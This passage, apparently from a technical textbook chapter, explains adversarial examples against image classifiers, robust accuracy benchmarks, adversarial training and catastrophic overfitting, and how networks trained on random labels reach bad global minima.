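from n pixel values between 0 and 1, and choose one class if s is positive and another if it is negative. An attacker may change each pixel value by at most ε. If the change to pixel i is dᵢ, the score changes by the sum of all the products wᵢdᵢ. Each product is largest when dᵢ has the full size ε and the same sign as wᵢ, and it then equals ε|wᵢ|. The largest possible shift is therefore

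ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

Reversing every sign lowers the score by the same amount.

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If every weight has size 0.02 and ε = 8/255, or eight of the steps between the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file, the largest shift in the score is 3,072 × 0.02 × 8/255, about 1.93. An original score of 1 would fall to −0.93, and the classifier would change its answer. In a logistic classifier, which converts the score into a probability, the probability of the correct class would drop from 73% to 28%.

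Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If a coin toss decides the sign of each change, the positive and negative products mostly cancel. The shift averages zero, and its standard deviation is ε times the square root of the sum of the squared weights, which here is 8/255 × 0.02 × √3,072, or about 0.035. The attacker's shift is about 55 times this standard deviation. The ratio is √n for n weights of equal size, so it grows with the number of pixels and reaches about 388 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

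Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made this argument and tested it on a logistic classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. With ε = 0.25, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. That ε is large, but the images are almost purely black and white, and people can still read them.

The fast gradient sign method applies the same idea to neural networks. Instead of the weights, the attacker uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. The calculation is much the same as in training, except that the image changes and the weights stay fixed. One network misclassified 89.4% of the resulting digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

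Researchers dispute whether linearity explains why deep networks fail on adversarial examples. A ReLU network is linear within small regions of input space, but its slopes change at the borders between them. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that images and their adversarial versions lay in different regions, and that the path between them was less linear than a path in a random direction. It concludes that the central assumption of the linear explanation is false. The calculation above is still exact for a linear classifier, and it shows that even a model this simple can have adversarial examples. For deep networks, it is better to treat the calculation as a rough guide to why small changes can add up.

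### Robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier gets right under every allowed change, such as any change of at most ε per pixel. Checking every change is impossible, because with ε = 8/255 each value in a small image can take up to 17 levels, which allows roughly 10³⁷⁸⁰ versions of a single image. Evaluators instead run an attack that searches for a version the classifier gets wrong, and count the images on which the search fails. A better search might have succeeded, so a weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is.

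Projected gradient descent (PGD), a common attack, changes an image in many small steps that raise the network's loss, while keeping it within ε of the original. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) reports that 40 PGD steps cut MobileNet's accuracy from 71.9% to 16.7% at the smallest ε tested. AutoAttack, a stronger evaluation, reduced it to 7.8%. VGG16's accuracy was 26.3% under PGD and 16.7% under AutoAttack.

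AutoAttack combines four attacks, and an image counts as robust only if the network still classifies it correctly under all of them. Three of the attacks use the network's gradients, while the fourth, Square Attack, uses only the network's outputs, which helps against defences that merely make the gradients uninformative. None of the attacks needs tuning for each network, so different laboratories can run the same test.

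*RobustBench* (2020) introduced a public leaderboard built on AutoAttack. It fixes the data set, the value of ε and the attack, and restricts which kinds of defence can enter. The organisers also accept adaptive attacks, which are designed against one particular defence. These can be more revealing, but according to the RobustBench site, they take a lot of time and cannot be standardised.

The leaderboard includes networks whose robust accuracy is lower under adaptive attacks than under AutoAttack. A defence called k-Winners-Take-All has 18.50% robust accuracy under AutoAttack but 7.40% under a more persistent version of AutoAttack's attacks. The network with the highest AutoAttack score, 75.28%, uses a method called MeanSparse. It ranks second because an adaptive attack lowers its robust accuracy to 73.10%.

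The table gives the leading results for three data sets. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small images in 10 and 100 classes. The CIFAR figures come from RobustBench's leaderboards as of April 2026, and the ImageNet figures come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares robust networks with ordinary ones.

| Network | ε | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 8/255 | 94.78% | 0.0% |
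| CIFAR-10, leader | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100, leader | 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, leader | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The ImageNet figure may be somewhat too high. That network also uses MeanSparse, and 62.12% is its score under AutoAttack alone.

All of these figures depend on ε, and a robust accuracy means very little without it. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a small network trained against PGD reached a robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 46.95% at ε = 8/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255.

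Attaching an image model to a language model doesn't make the image model robust. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) tested LLaVA-v1.5, which answers questions about images and had no adversarial training. Under adversarial attack with ε = 4/255, it averaged 1.0 across four captioning and question-answering benchmarks and scored zero on two of them. Versions with adversarial training did much better.

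### What the remedies gain and cost

**Augmentation** trains the network on altered copies of its images. It takes little extra computation and often works well, but the benefit may not extend to other alterations. According to *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026), networks trained on one corruption fail to generalise to corruptions they have not seen. Methods such as AugMix, which chains together varied alterations, are designed to avoid this by training on a wider range of them.

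Retraining a finished network on corrupted images can backfire. *AR2* (2025), which proposes a way to repair networks against particular corruptions, reports that plain fine-tuning left a corruption error of 82.0% on the corrupted version of CIFAR-10, against 30.4% for its own method. For Gaussian noise, plain fine-tuning gave 166.0%, worse than the reference network. On ImageNet-C, the proposed method maintained or improved robustness in 138 of 210 comparisons and reduced it in the other 72.

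Adversarial training, covered in the next section, augments the training data with adversarial images. The networks at the top of robustness leaderboards are trained this way, but the method usually requires more computation and somewhat lowers accuracy on clean images.

**More data and larger models** help against a broad range of changes. Across six categories of altered images, Zimmerli and colleagues found that accuracy dropped about 3.2 percentage points less with each tenfold increase in training data. By their fitted line, going from 1.2 million images to 22 billion, about 18,000 times as many, would shrink the drop from roughly 36% to 23%. A tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a drop 13.4 points smaller. Models with more data also tended to be larger, so these two simple fits partly count the same benefit twice.

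The quality of the data seemed to matter more than the amount. DINOv2-G had the lowest overall loss, 10.3%, and models trained on about 155 times as much data only came close. None of these tests used the network's gradients, so they are weak evidence of robust accuracy in the stricter sense.

Extra data also helps adversarial training. The leading model on CIFAR-10 used 300 million synthetic images, while CIFAR-10 itself has 50,000 training images. Zimmerli and colleagues cite a study of such scaling in which robust accuracy levelled off near 90%, partly because some of the altered images also fooled people.

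Detection leaves the classifier unchanged and tries to reject unfamiliar inputs before anyone acts on its answer. The simplest detector rejects an image when the classifier's highest class probability is low. This can catch some out-of-distribution images, but it can fail badly on adversarial ones, for which Goodfellow and colleagues measured 97.6% confidence. More elaborate detectors look for unusual patterns in the image or in the activity of the network's layers.

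A detector's main drawback is that it also rejects good images. If one image in 1,000 is bad, and a detector catches 95% of bad images but wrongly rejects 5% of good ones, then out of 100,000 images it rejects 95 bad ones and 4,995 good ones, so about 98% of its rejections are wrong. Someone also has to decide what happens after a rejection, which is easier for a photo archive than for a moving car.

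*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that AutoAttack is unrealistically strong at ε = 8/255, because even simple detectors identify its images almost perfectly. This is a fair point about systems that have a detector, but AutoAttack isn't designed to evade detectors, and a real attacker might try to. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods in a 2017 paper that Hendrycks and Dietterich cite.

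### Whether robustness must cost clean accuracy

In the table above, the robust CIFAR-10 network is only 1.1 points less accurate on clean images than the ordinary one. That gap understates the accuracy lost to robust training, because the robust network is larger and was trained on 300 million extra images. The best ordinary network in Bunzel's comparison reaches 99.5%, 5.8 points more than the robust one.

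Bunzel made this kind of comparison for 186 robust networks. Their average shortfall against the best ordinary network ranged from 7.7 to 29.5 points, depending on the data set and the type of attack. This partly reflects older designs, so comparing them with ordinary networks of the same design is more informative. Where an exact match was available, the average shortfall was between 4.0 and 14.0 points. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) trained the same ImageNet networks both ways and found a shortfall of about 10 points.

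Adversarial training doesn't always lower accuracy on clean images. *RobustART* (2021) found that a very mild form, with ε = 0.5/255, raised the clean accuracy of transformers, though it lowered that of convolutional networks, an older type of image classifier. That ε is an eighth of the usual value for ImageNet, so this doesn't show that a network can become strongly robust without losing clean accuracy.

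Another approach combines an ordinary network with a robust one. One such combination, MixedNUTS, reaches 95.19% clean accuracy and 69.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its robust accuracy is four percentage points below the leader's, and it needs two networks.

Bunzel also describes a theoretical dispute over whether the trade-off is inherent. Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2019 that it is, while Pang and colleagues argued in 2022 that a better definition of robustness could reconcile it with accuracy. An invented task shows how a trade-off could be unavoidable. Each label is +1 or −1. One input is a strong cue that equals the label 95% of the time. Another 3,072 inputs are weak cues, each equal to 0.05 times the label plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

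Adding up the weak cues averages out most of the noise and gives the right label about 99.7% of the time. But an attacker who can change each input by 0.1 can shift each weak cue's average from 0.05 to −0.05, which drops the accuracy of the sum to about 0.3%. A change of 0.1 barely affects the strong cue, so a classifier that uses only that cue is 95% accurate with or without an attack. On this task, a classifier has to give up the weak cues to be robust, which lowers its clean accuracy by nearly five percentage points.

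It is unclear how closely classifying photographs resembles this task. People recognise objects accurately, and Hendrycks and Dietterich point out that small changes to an image don't fool them. This suggests that photographs contain enough reliable cues for a classifier to be both accurate and robust, at least to changes too small to mislead a person. If so, the loss of clean accuracy measured so far in robust networks comes from current networks and training methods, and it could shrink. It has already shrunk on ImageNet, where the average clean accuracy of robust networks rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those published in 2024, but Bunzel found no robust network that matched the best ordinary one.

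## Training on adversarial images that are too strong

The adversarial images in the previous section did no lasting damage because the networks had already finished training. Adversarial training uses such images while a network's weights are still changing. An attack that is too strong may leave the network giving the same answer to every image, and one that is too crude may cause it to suddenly lose the robustness it had gained.

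### Training against the worst allowed change

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as one optimisation problem inside another:

minimise over w the average, over examples (x, y), of max L(w, x + d, y)

Here w stands for the weights, L for the loss, and d for a change to the image x. The maximum is taken over all allowed changes, usually those of at most ε per pixel. The attacker picks the change that raises the loss most, and training adjusts the weights to make that highest loss as low as possible. Researchers call this a min-max problem. Some also call it a saddle point problem, but that name refers to the form of the problem, not to a place where training stalls.

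Each training step first runs an attack such as PGD on every image in the minibatch, then updates the weights by gradient descent on the changed images. The attack could stop at a poor local maximum of the loss. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting PGD 100,000 times on each of several images, and it kept reaching nearly the same loss. A single run therefore gives a fair estimate of the worst case, although a rare and much worse change could still exist.

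Adversarial images change with the weights because the attack runs again at every step, whereas the corrupted example that killed the single ReLU unit in the first section stayed fixed. But each setting of the weights still has one worst-case loss, so these losses still form a surface, and ε determines its shape.

### When the constant answer is best

A classifier with one weight shows how a large ε can ruin training. It has two training examples, x = 0.5 in class +1 and x = −0.5 in class −1, and predicts the class from the sign of the score wx. The margin is the score multiplied by the correct label, so it is positive when the prediction is right. The logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−margin)). At w = 0, the classifier gives both classes a probability of one half for every input, and the loss is log 2, or about 0.693.

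An attacker who can move x by ε can lower the margin by ε|w|. The worst-case margin on both examples is therefore (0.5 − ε)w when w is positive and −(0.5 + ε)|w| when w is negative. A negative w is always worse than w = 0, which gives a margin of 0.

| ε | Worst-case margin for w > 0 | Loss at w = 10 | Slope of the loss just above w = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5w | 0.007 | −0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.2w | 0.127 | −0.10 |
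| 0.49 | 0.01w | 0.644 | −0.005 |
| 0.6 | −0.1w | 1.313 | +0.05 |

At ε = 0.3 the loss falls as w grows, so training separates the classes. At ε = 0.6 the margin is at best −0.1|w|, which is negative for every w except zero, so the global minimum is w = 0, where the classifier gives every input the same output. If training on clean data had already brought w to 10, training under this attack would return it to zero, and the loss would decrease throughout.

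A more powerful classifier could not do better at ε = 0.6, because the attacker can move both examples to x = 0, where no classifier can give two different answers. Images have a similar limit. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an attacker with ε of 0.5 or more can turn every image into the same uniform grey (Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban, 2020, *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*), so no network can do better than guessing.

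In the row for ε = 0.49, the problem is instead that training starts on a plateau, where the slope is 50 times gentler than on clean data. A correct solution exists, and no bad minimum blocks the way to it.

*On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) proves that for linear classifiers with any number of classes, all-zero weights are a global minimum when ε is large enough. The adversarial loss of these models is convex (bowl-shaped), so every local minimum is global. A linear classifier that ends up constant has therefore reached the lowest adversarial loss possible at that ε. The remedy is a smaller ε. If the attack stopped altogether, training would immediately move the one-weight classifier away from w = 0, because the clean loss has a nonzero slope there.

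### Deep networks that stay near their starting point

The theorem doesn't cover deep networks, whose adversarial loss is not convex. A deep network starts with small random weights, which usually make its outputs nearly the same for every image. Its outputs may stay that way simply because training never moves the weights far enough from where they started.

Liu and colleagues tracked ResNet18 classifiers through their first 2,000 minibatches on CIFAR-10 to see how ε affects early training. With a small ε, the gradients were large, the weights moved quickly and the training error fell. The gradients were small when ε was large, and the weights stayed close to their initial values, as one would expect on a plateau.

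Training on strong attacks also encourages dead units, because changing the image doesn't affect a unit that always outputs zero. If every unit in a layer dies, the network is stuck among constant classifiers. According to Liu and colleagues, this mostly happens in narrow networks trained with a large ε. If the layer is also dead on clean images, going back to training on them won't revive it.

On clean data the gradient had almost vanished by the last 2,000 minibatches, but under attack it stayed large, and it was larger for larger ε. This is because a tiny change in the weights can switch the attacker's best move, which makes the gradient jump. In the one-weight example with ε = 0.6, the slope jumps from −0.55 to 0.05 as w passes zero. Gradient descent with a fixed learning rate keeps stepping back and forth across that point and never settles.

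Liu and colleagues also estimated the 20 largest eigenvalues of the Hessian at the end of training. These grew with ε, even after a correction for the size of the loss, so the loss surface curved more sharply around the final weights. The paper calls these points sharper minima, although the largest eigenvalues alone aren't enough to show that they are minima. When ε was large, paths between separately trained networks had to pass through higher losses, whereas flat paths were easy to find for clean training.

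### Raising the allowance gradually

Starting training from good weights tests whether the constant answer is the best available or only the easiest to reach. If the network still performs well after training, a better solution exists and ordinary training failed to find it.

Shaeiri and colleagues ran this test on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Adversarial training from random weights failed to reduce the training loss when ε exceeded about 0.35. But a network trained first at ε = 0.3 and then for five epochs (passes through the data) at ε = 0.4 reached 90% robust accuracy at 0.4. Raising ε from zero by 0.01 per epoch worked about as well.

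| Training on MNIST | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at ε = 0.3 | Accuracy at ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.3 throughout | 98% | 91% | 15% |
| ε = 0.3, then 0.4 | 98% | 94% | 90% |
| ε raised from 0 to 0.4 | 98% | 95% | 91% |

So the problem at ε = 0.4 was the network's initial weights. Starting from weights trained on clean images did not help, which suggests that the network must already be somewhat robust before it is trained on the stronger attack.

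The results were weaker on CIFAR-10. Raising ε from 8/255 to 16/255 during training gave 32% robust accuracy at 16/255, compared with 18% for a network trained only at 8/255. Raising it straight to 32/255 gave 16% robust accuracy at 32/255 and cut clean accuracy from 87% to 33%. Every gradual schedule that Shaeiri and colleagues tried on CIFAR-10 failed.

Liu and colleagues had more success with schedules that start at ε = 0, rise to the target along a straight line or a cosine curve, and then stay there. On MNIST with a target of 0.4, these schedules worked over a wider range of learning rates than a constant ε. They also helped very narrow networks train. A network with only 4 and 8 channels in its two convolutional layers failed to train at a constant ε of 0.4 but did well with a schedule. It therefore had enough capacity for a robust solution, but training at a constant ε didn't reach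 one.

Liu and colleagues did successfully train a wider network with a constant ε of 0.4. Its robust error under PGD was 8.6%, compared with 6.7% using the linear schedule. This conflicts with Shaeiri and colleagues' report that training failed at the same ε. One difference is that Liu and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0001, while Shaeiri and colleagues used 0.001 in their main experiments. However, Shaeiri and colleagues say that trying other learning rates made little difference. Liu and colleagues' result still shows that 0.4 isn't a fixed limit for training from random weights.

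Scheduling ε adds little at the usual ε for CIFAR-10, where training already works. It raised ResNet18's robust accuracy under PGD from 45.0% to 46.5%. Liu and colleagues also restarted the schedule twice during training and combined the three resulting networks, which reached 51.4%, compared with 51.0% for the same combination with a constant ε.

Another option is to vary ε between images. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (Fakorede, Atsague and Tian, 2024) multiplies the usual 8/255 by e^(αm), where α is a constant and m is the probability the network gives the correct class minus the highest probability it gives any other. Misclassified images get a smaller ε, and images classified correctly with confidence get a larger one. The paper reports better robustness, but only at strengths close to those where training already works, so its results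 are not evidence that the method helps a network stop giving the same answer for every image.

Shaeiri and colleagues also got a misleadingly high score at ε = 0.5, a strength at which no network can do better than guessing. Their network scored 80% against the attack used in training because it had learned to defeat that one weak attack. Its score fell to 30% against a PGD attack with more and smaller steps, and to below 20% against another attack.

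### Catastrophic overfitting

The same thing can happen at ordinary values of ε when training uses an attack that takes very little compute. Each PGD step requires a gradient computation, so training against a ten-step attack takes about 11 per minibatch, including the one that updates the weights. Fast adversarial training replaces PGD with a single step, usually the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), and needs only two.

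A network trained with FGSM can do well for many epochs and then lose nearly all its robustness to multi-step attacks. *Fast is better than free* (2020) named this catastrophic overfitting. It differs from robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy declines gradually. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), FGSM training without early stopping ended at 0.00% robust accuracy, while training against ten-step PGD reached 50.48%.

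*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) records the collapse on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. It came between epochs 19 and 21 in three runs. In one of them, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within an epoch. In a repeat run with finer measurements, the steep part of the fall took only 75 minibatches.

Over one stretch of 100 minibatches, PGD accuracy fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80% and the network kept resisting FGSM. The cosine between the directions of the FGSM and PGD attacks fell from 0.82 to 0.00 (1 means identical and 0 unrelated). FGSM no longer found harmful changes, so the network was in effect training on clean images. Even accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86%, which wrongly suggested that the network was becoming more robust.

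The cosine fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 minibatches before the collapse, which was some warning, but measurements taken once per epoch did not show the drop. The images with the smallest clean margins tended to lose their robustness first, and the order was similar in a second run with different random choices.

### Why the one-step attack stops working

FGSM treats the loss as a straight line over the whole distance ε. If the loss curves within that distance, the single step can land somewhere harmless. Starting the attack from a random point within ε of the original image helps. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* argues that this is because the random start makes the final change smaller on average, so the straight-line approximation is better. The collapse returned when the step was too large, which supports this explanation. At ε = 16/255, training with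 a random start reached only 22.24% robust accuracy, compared with 30.65% for PGD training.

*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* found an early sign of the distortion: before the collapse, a few attacked images already had a lower loss than their originals, even though the attack is meant to raise the loss. Penalising changes in these abnormal examples prevented the collapse, which is better evidence that they contribute to it than their appearance alone.

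*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, where a pattern in the input triggers a particular answer. It attributes the collapse to the narrow range of directions that one-step attacks produce. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found that a collapsed network had almost completely forgotten the features that several classes share. This forgetting could equally be a result of the collapse or its cause.

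Pan explains the collapse by the shape of the loss surface. During training, Pan kept a running average of the weights, which stayed robust through the collapse, and measured the loss along the straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along this line, but after the collapse the current weights had lost 69% to 77% of the robustness. No barrier separated the two sets of weights, and the collapsed weights did not have a lower training loss. Because the training loss was nearly flat between them, it did almost nothing to move the network back toward the robust weights.

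That is good evidence against a deep local minimum. Pan explains the movement as drift caused by random noise in the gradients, but this explanation is less secure. It assumes that the drift has no preferred direction, and Pan acknowledges that this assumption fails for plain FGSM training, the method used in the measurements.

### Whether further training reverses the collapse

More training with the same one-step attack generally doesn't restore robustness, because that attack no longer produces useful examples. Training on clean images shouldn't help either, since the collapsed network's training is already close to that.

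A stronger attack can reverse the collapse. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) switched to PGD for a few minibatches whenever FGSM training collapsed. The network collapsed and recovered several times but remained robust. Without PGD, FGSM training with a random start collapsed after about 15,000 minibatches. The collapsed network therefore stays trapped if training continues with FGSM alone, but it can recover if PGD is added.

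Going back to earlier weights also works if it happens in time. *Fast is better than free* proposed checking PGD accuracy on a small minibatch and stopping when it drops. Pan instead resets the weights to their running average when PGD accuracy on held-out images falls more than 8 percentage points below its best, then continues training. One run with this method finished with 50.61% robust accuracy. With a threshold of 10 points, the same run reset one epoch later, when the average was already damaged, and finished at 7.94%.

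Most other fixes try to prevent the collapse. Starting each attack from a random point may only postpone it. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), a random start moved the onset from about epoch 20 to epoch 70. That paper's own method starts each attack from information saved earlier in training, which makes the one-step attack stronger. *SORA* (2026) describes methods that adapt the size of the attack step during training. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism* reports that shrinking the weights with L2 regularisation failed, and that clipping them helped only partly, because the collapse could still return at any time.

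The table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. Pan took all but the last row from the published results of *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), which compares fast methods under the same conditions. Each run is scored at its best checkpoint, which is why plain FGSM scores well above zero.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 44.33% | 21.44% | 17.04% |
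| PGD with averaged weights | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% |
| FGSM | 37.28% | 16.62% | 14.87% |
| FGSM with random start | 43.09% | 21.42% | 16.33% |
| LIET, a recent one-step method | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% |
| Pan's one-step method | 50.45% | 27.15% | 20.47% |

Pan's method also penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet it never needed a reset, so the penalties account for its success there. On CIFAR-10, two of four runs collapsed without the reset rule and none of four did with it. Pan calculates that no collapses in four runs is consistent with a true collapse rate as high as 53%, so the result doesn't show that the problem has gone. The reset rule can't fix plain FGSM training, because the averaged weights eventually deteriorate too. It also works only if the collapse shows up on the held-out images. In one run it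 did not, and PGD accuracy on those images stayed at 59% while accuracy on the test images fell to about 26%.

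## Training on random labels first and true labels afterwards

The collapsed networks in the previous section still classified clean images well. But a network trained first on random labels can misclassify more than two in five clean test images, even when it classifies every clean training image correctly.

### Memorising random labels

A network can fit random labels only by memorising each image. Standard image classifiers have enough weights to do this. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) describes the 2017 experiments in which Zhang and colleagues trained popular networks on random labels and reached near-perfect training accuracy.

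A network that can fit any labels can presumably fit correct labels on the training images and wrong labels on all the test images, so bad global minima very likely exist. At such a minimum, the network would have perfect training accuracy and zero test accuracy. But training from a random start normally avoids these solutions.

Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, found starting weights from which training reaches bad global minima. They made several copies of every training image, set a random share of the pixels in each copy to zero, and gave each copy a random label. They trained a network until it fit all the copies, or as many as it could. Then they kept the weights and trained on the original images with the true labels.

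The experiments used four networks (VGG16, ResNet18, ResNet50 and DenseNet40) on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CINIC-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet. Plain training used only gradient descent on minibatches, usually called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The full recipe added data augmentation (random crops and flips), L2 regularisation and momentum. The table shows test accuracy for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs, with gaps calculated from the unrounded figures.

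| Training on the true labels | Random start | Random-label start | Recovery gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 84.8% | 56.0% | 28.8 |
| Augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% | 4.0 |
| L2 | 87.4% | 83.2% | 4.2 |
| Momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% | 0.2 |
| Augmentation and L2 | 94.7% | 94.2% | 0.5 |
| Augmentation and momentum | 93.4% | 92.8% | 0.7 |
| L2 and momentum | 89.1% | 88.9% | 0.1 |
| All three | 95.3% | 95.3% | 0.0 |

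Training accuracy was at least 99.99% in every row, so none of these gaps comes from a failure to fit the training data. With plain SGD, the drop in test accuracy reached about 40 points on CIFAR-100, and it was smaller for DenseNet40 than for the other networks. Making more randomly labelled copies increased the drop, steeply at first and then more slowly, but the full recipe was unaffected.

### Why plain SGD stops there

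When training switches to the true labels, the network gets about nine in ten of them wrong, because it has learned random labels, which on a ten-class task are right only a tenth of the time. The gradient is therefore large at first. Training lowers the loss until the network fits every true label, and by then the gradient is almost zero.

The loss is an average of terms that cannot be negative, so if it is zero, every term is zero, and so is every example's gradient. As with the dead unit in the first section, there is then no minibatch noise to move the weights. Such a point is a global minimum because the loss cannot go below zero, so we don't need the Hessian to classify it, as we did for the strict local minimum built from ten points earlier. It is a bad minimum because its test accuracy is low.

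In practice the loss only comes close to zero. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, the logistic loss extended to many classes, which keeps falling slightly as the network becomes more confident. The weights can therefore still drift, but the loss does little to move them towards a solution that does better on the test images.

Liu and colleagues illustrate such a solution with two well-separated clusters of points in the plane, 50 in each class. A small network trained from a random start draws a simple boundary midway between the clusters. After the network memorises random labels, its boundary winds between individual points. Training it on the true labels then removes the errors, but the boundary stays needlessly complicated and passes close to some points.

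There is some evidence of the same complexity inside larger networks. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) compared weight matrices after training on true and on random labels. The inner layers' matrices had a much higher rank after training on random labels, so these layers combined their inputs in many more independent ways. The paper suggests that true classes share structure, which allows simpler weights.

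### What augmentation, L2 and momentum change

Augmentation and L2 regularisation change the loss surface, so the bad global minimum is no longer a minimum. A network that has memorised an image may misclassify a shifted or mirrored copy of it, and that error produces a gradient. L2 regularisation penalises large weights, so it keeps pulling them towards zero even when the network makes no errors.

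At each step, L2 multiplies every weight by slightly less than one before the gradient update changes it further. With the L2 coefficient (0.0005), batch size (128) and 350-epoch schedule that Liu and colleagues used, the starting weights' direct contribution shrinks to an estimated 4% of its original size. Momentum of 0.9 makes this steady shrinkage roughly ten times as strong, which reduces the contribution to almost zero. These estimates ignore the starting weights' influence on later gradients, but they are consistent with the table. L2 alone left a gap of 4.2 points, with results that varied widely between runs, while L2 with momentum left a gap of 0.1.

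Liu and colleagues conclude that explicit regularisation matters far more to the success of large networks than researchers had thought. The momentum row complicates this conclusion, because momentum closed nearly the whole gap by itself even though it adds no preference for simple solutions and leaves the loss surface unchanged. It probably helped by making the early steps much longer, which moved the network away from its starting point before it had fitted the labels.

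The size of the steps therefore also seems to matter. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an unusual schedule or a very large learning rate for a few steps could probably let plain SGD escape too. They say they kept to standard schedules to isolate the effect of regularisation.

### The same trap without any bad data

In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) produced a very similar failure just by making the random starting weights larger. They trained ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 using plain SGD with a low learning rate of 0.001 and a batch size of 128. Training accuracy exceeded 99.5% at every starting scale, but test accuracy fell from 85.0% with the smallest weights to 58.6% with the largest. Their standard recipe, with a learning rate of 0.1, momentum, L2 regularization and data augmentation, reached 94.2% test accuracy and removed the difference between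 starting scales.

This experiment also tests whether such networks are trapped or just learning slowly. Extending the low-rate training from 300 to 5,000 epochs left the difference essentially unchanged. The random-label experiments didn't run for nearly as long, but the similarity suggests that longer training wouldn't have helped those networks either.

Das and colleagues propose that plain SGD forgets its starting point at a rate that depends on the sum of the squared learning rates, divided by the batch size. By this measure, training for 5,000 epochs instead of 300 produces about 17 times as much forgetting, while a tenfold increase in the learning rate produces 100 times as much and a hundredfold increase 10,000 times. The results follow this order:

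| Change to plain SGD, batch size 128 | Spread in test accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 26.5 |
| 5,000 epochs | about the same |
| Learning rate 0.01 | 23.8 |
| Learning rate 0.1 | 8.1 |
| Learning rate 0.01 with strong L2 | 0.3 |

Momentum barely helped at the low learning rate and this batch size. Liu and colleagues started with a rate 100 times higher, which may be why momentum worked so well for them. Adam reduced the spread to 4.3 points even at the low rate, so starting weights that trap one optimiser can have only a minor effect on another.

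### How far the weights move

Liu and colleagues also measured how far each network's weights moved, and interpreted the results as evidence that the full recipe escapes the region around the random-label solution. Their measure is

distance = ‖W_end − W_start‖ / ‖W_end‖

where ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, plain SGD moved the weights by 0.21 after random labels, compared with 0.95 from a random start. This supports the view that plain SGD makes only small repairs to the memorising network. With the full recipe the distance was 12.4, about 60 times as large.

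Most of that factor of 60 comes from the denominator, because L2 shrinks the final weights. The formula would also give 12.4 if the weights kept exactly the same direction and shrank to 1/13.4 of their original size. The network might still compute much the same function after such a change, because many layers of a ResNet are followed by a normalisation step that cancels changes in scale.

Dividing by the size of the starting weights instead gives a fairer comparison. The triangle inequality puts the full recipe's distance between 0.93 and 1.09 on this scale, and plain SGD's between 0.17 and 0.26, so the full recipe moved the weights about four to six times as far. This difference is still substantial, but the distance doesn't separate shrinkage from a change of direction, so test accuracy is better evidence of escape.

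The random-label solution was at a distance of 0.87 from the random start, slightly closer than the solution that plain SGD found with true labels. So bad global minima exist about as close to a random start as the solutions SGD normally finds, although training on true labels usually doesn't lead to them.

### Escaping through label noise

Further training with some wrong labels can also get the network out of a poor minimum, provided that those labels keep changing. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, prepared a ResNet18 in much the same way, with ten copies of each CIFAR-10 image and 10% of the pixels zeroed. After 1,000 further epochs on the true labels, its test accuracy was 48%. They then continued training, randomly flipping each label with probability 0.2 at every step. The network came within 1% of the accuracy that ordinary SGD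 reached from a random start. This training used no data augmentation or L2 regularization, and the main runs used no momentum.

The network can't memorise these wrong labels because an image's label may be different the next time it appears. The flips also prevent the gradients from vanishing, so the weights keep moving along the set of solutions that fit the true labels.

A network with two weights shows where this movement leads. It outputs uvx, and its only training example is x = 1, y = 1. Every pair with uv = 1 is a global minimum. Let r be the output minus the target, and let the loss be r²/2. One step of gradient descent changes the weights to

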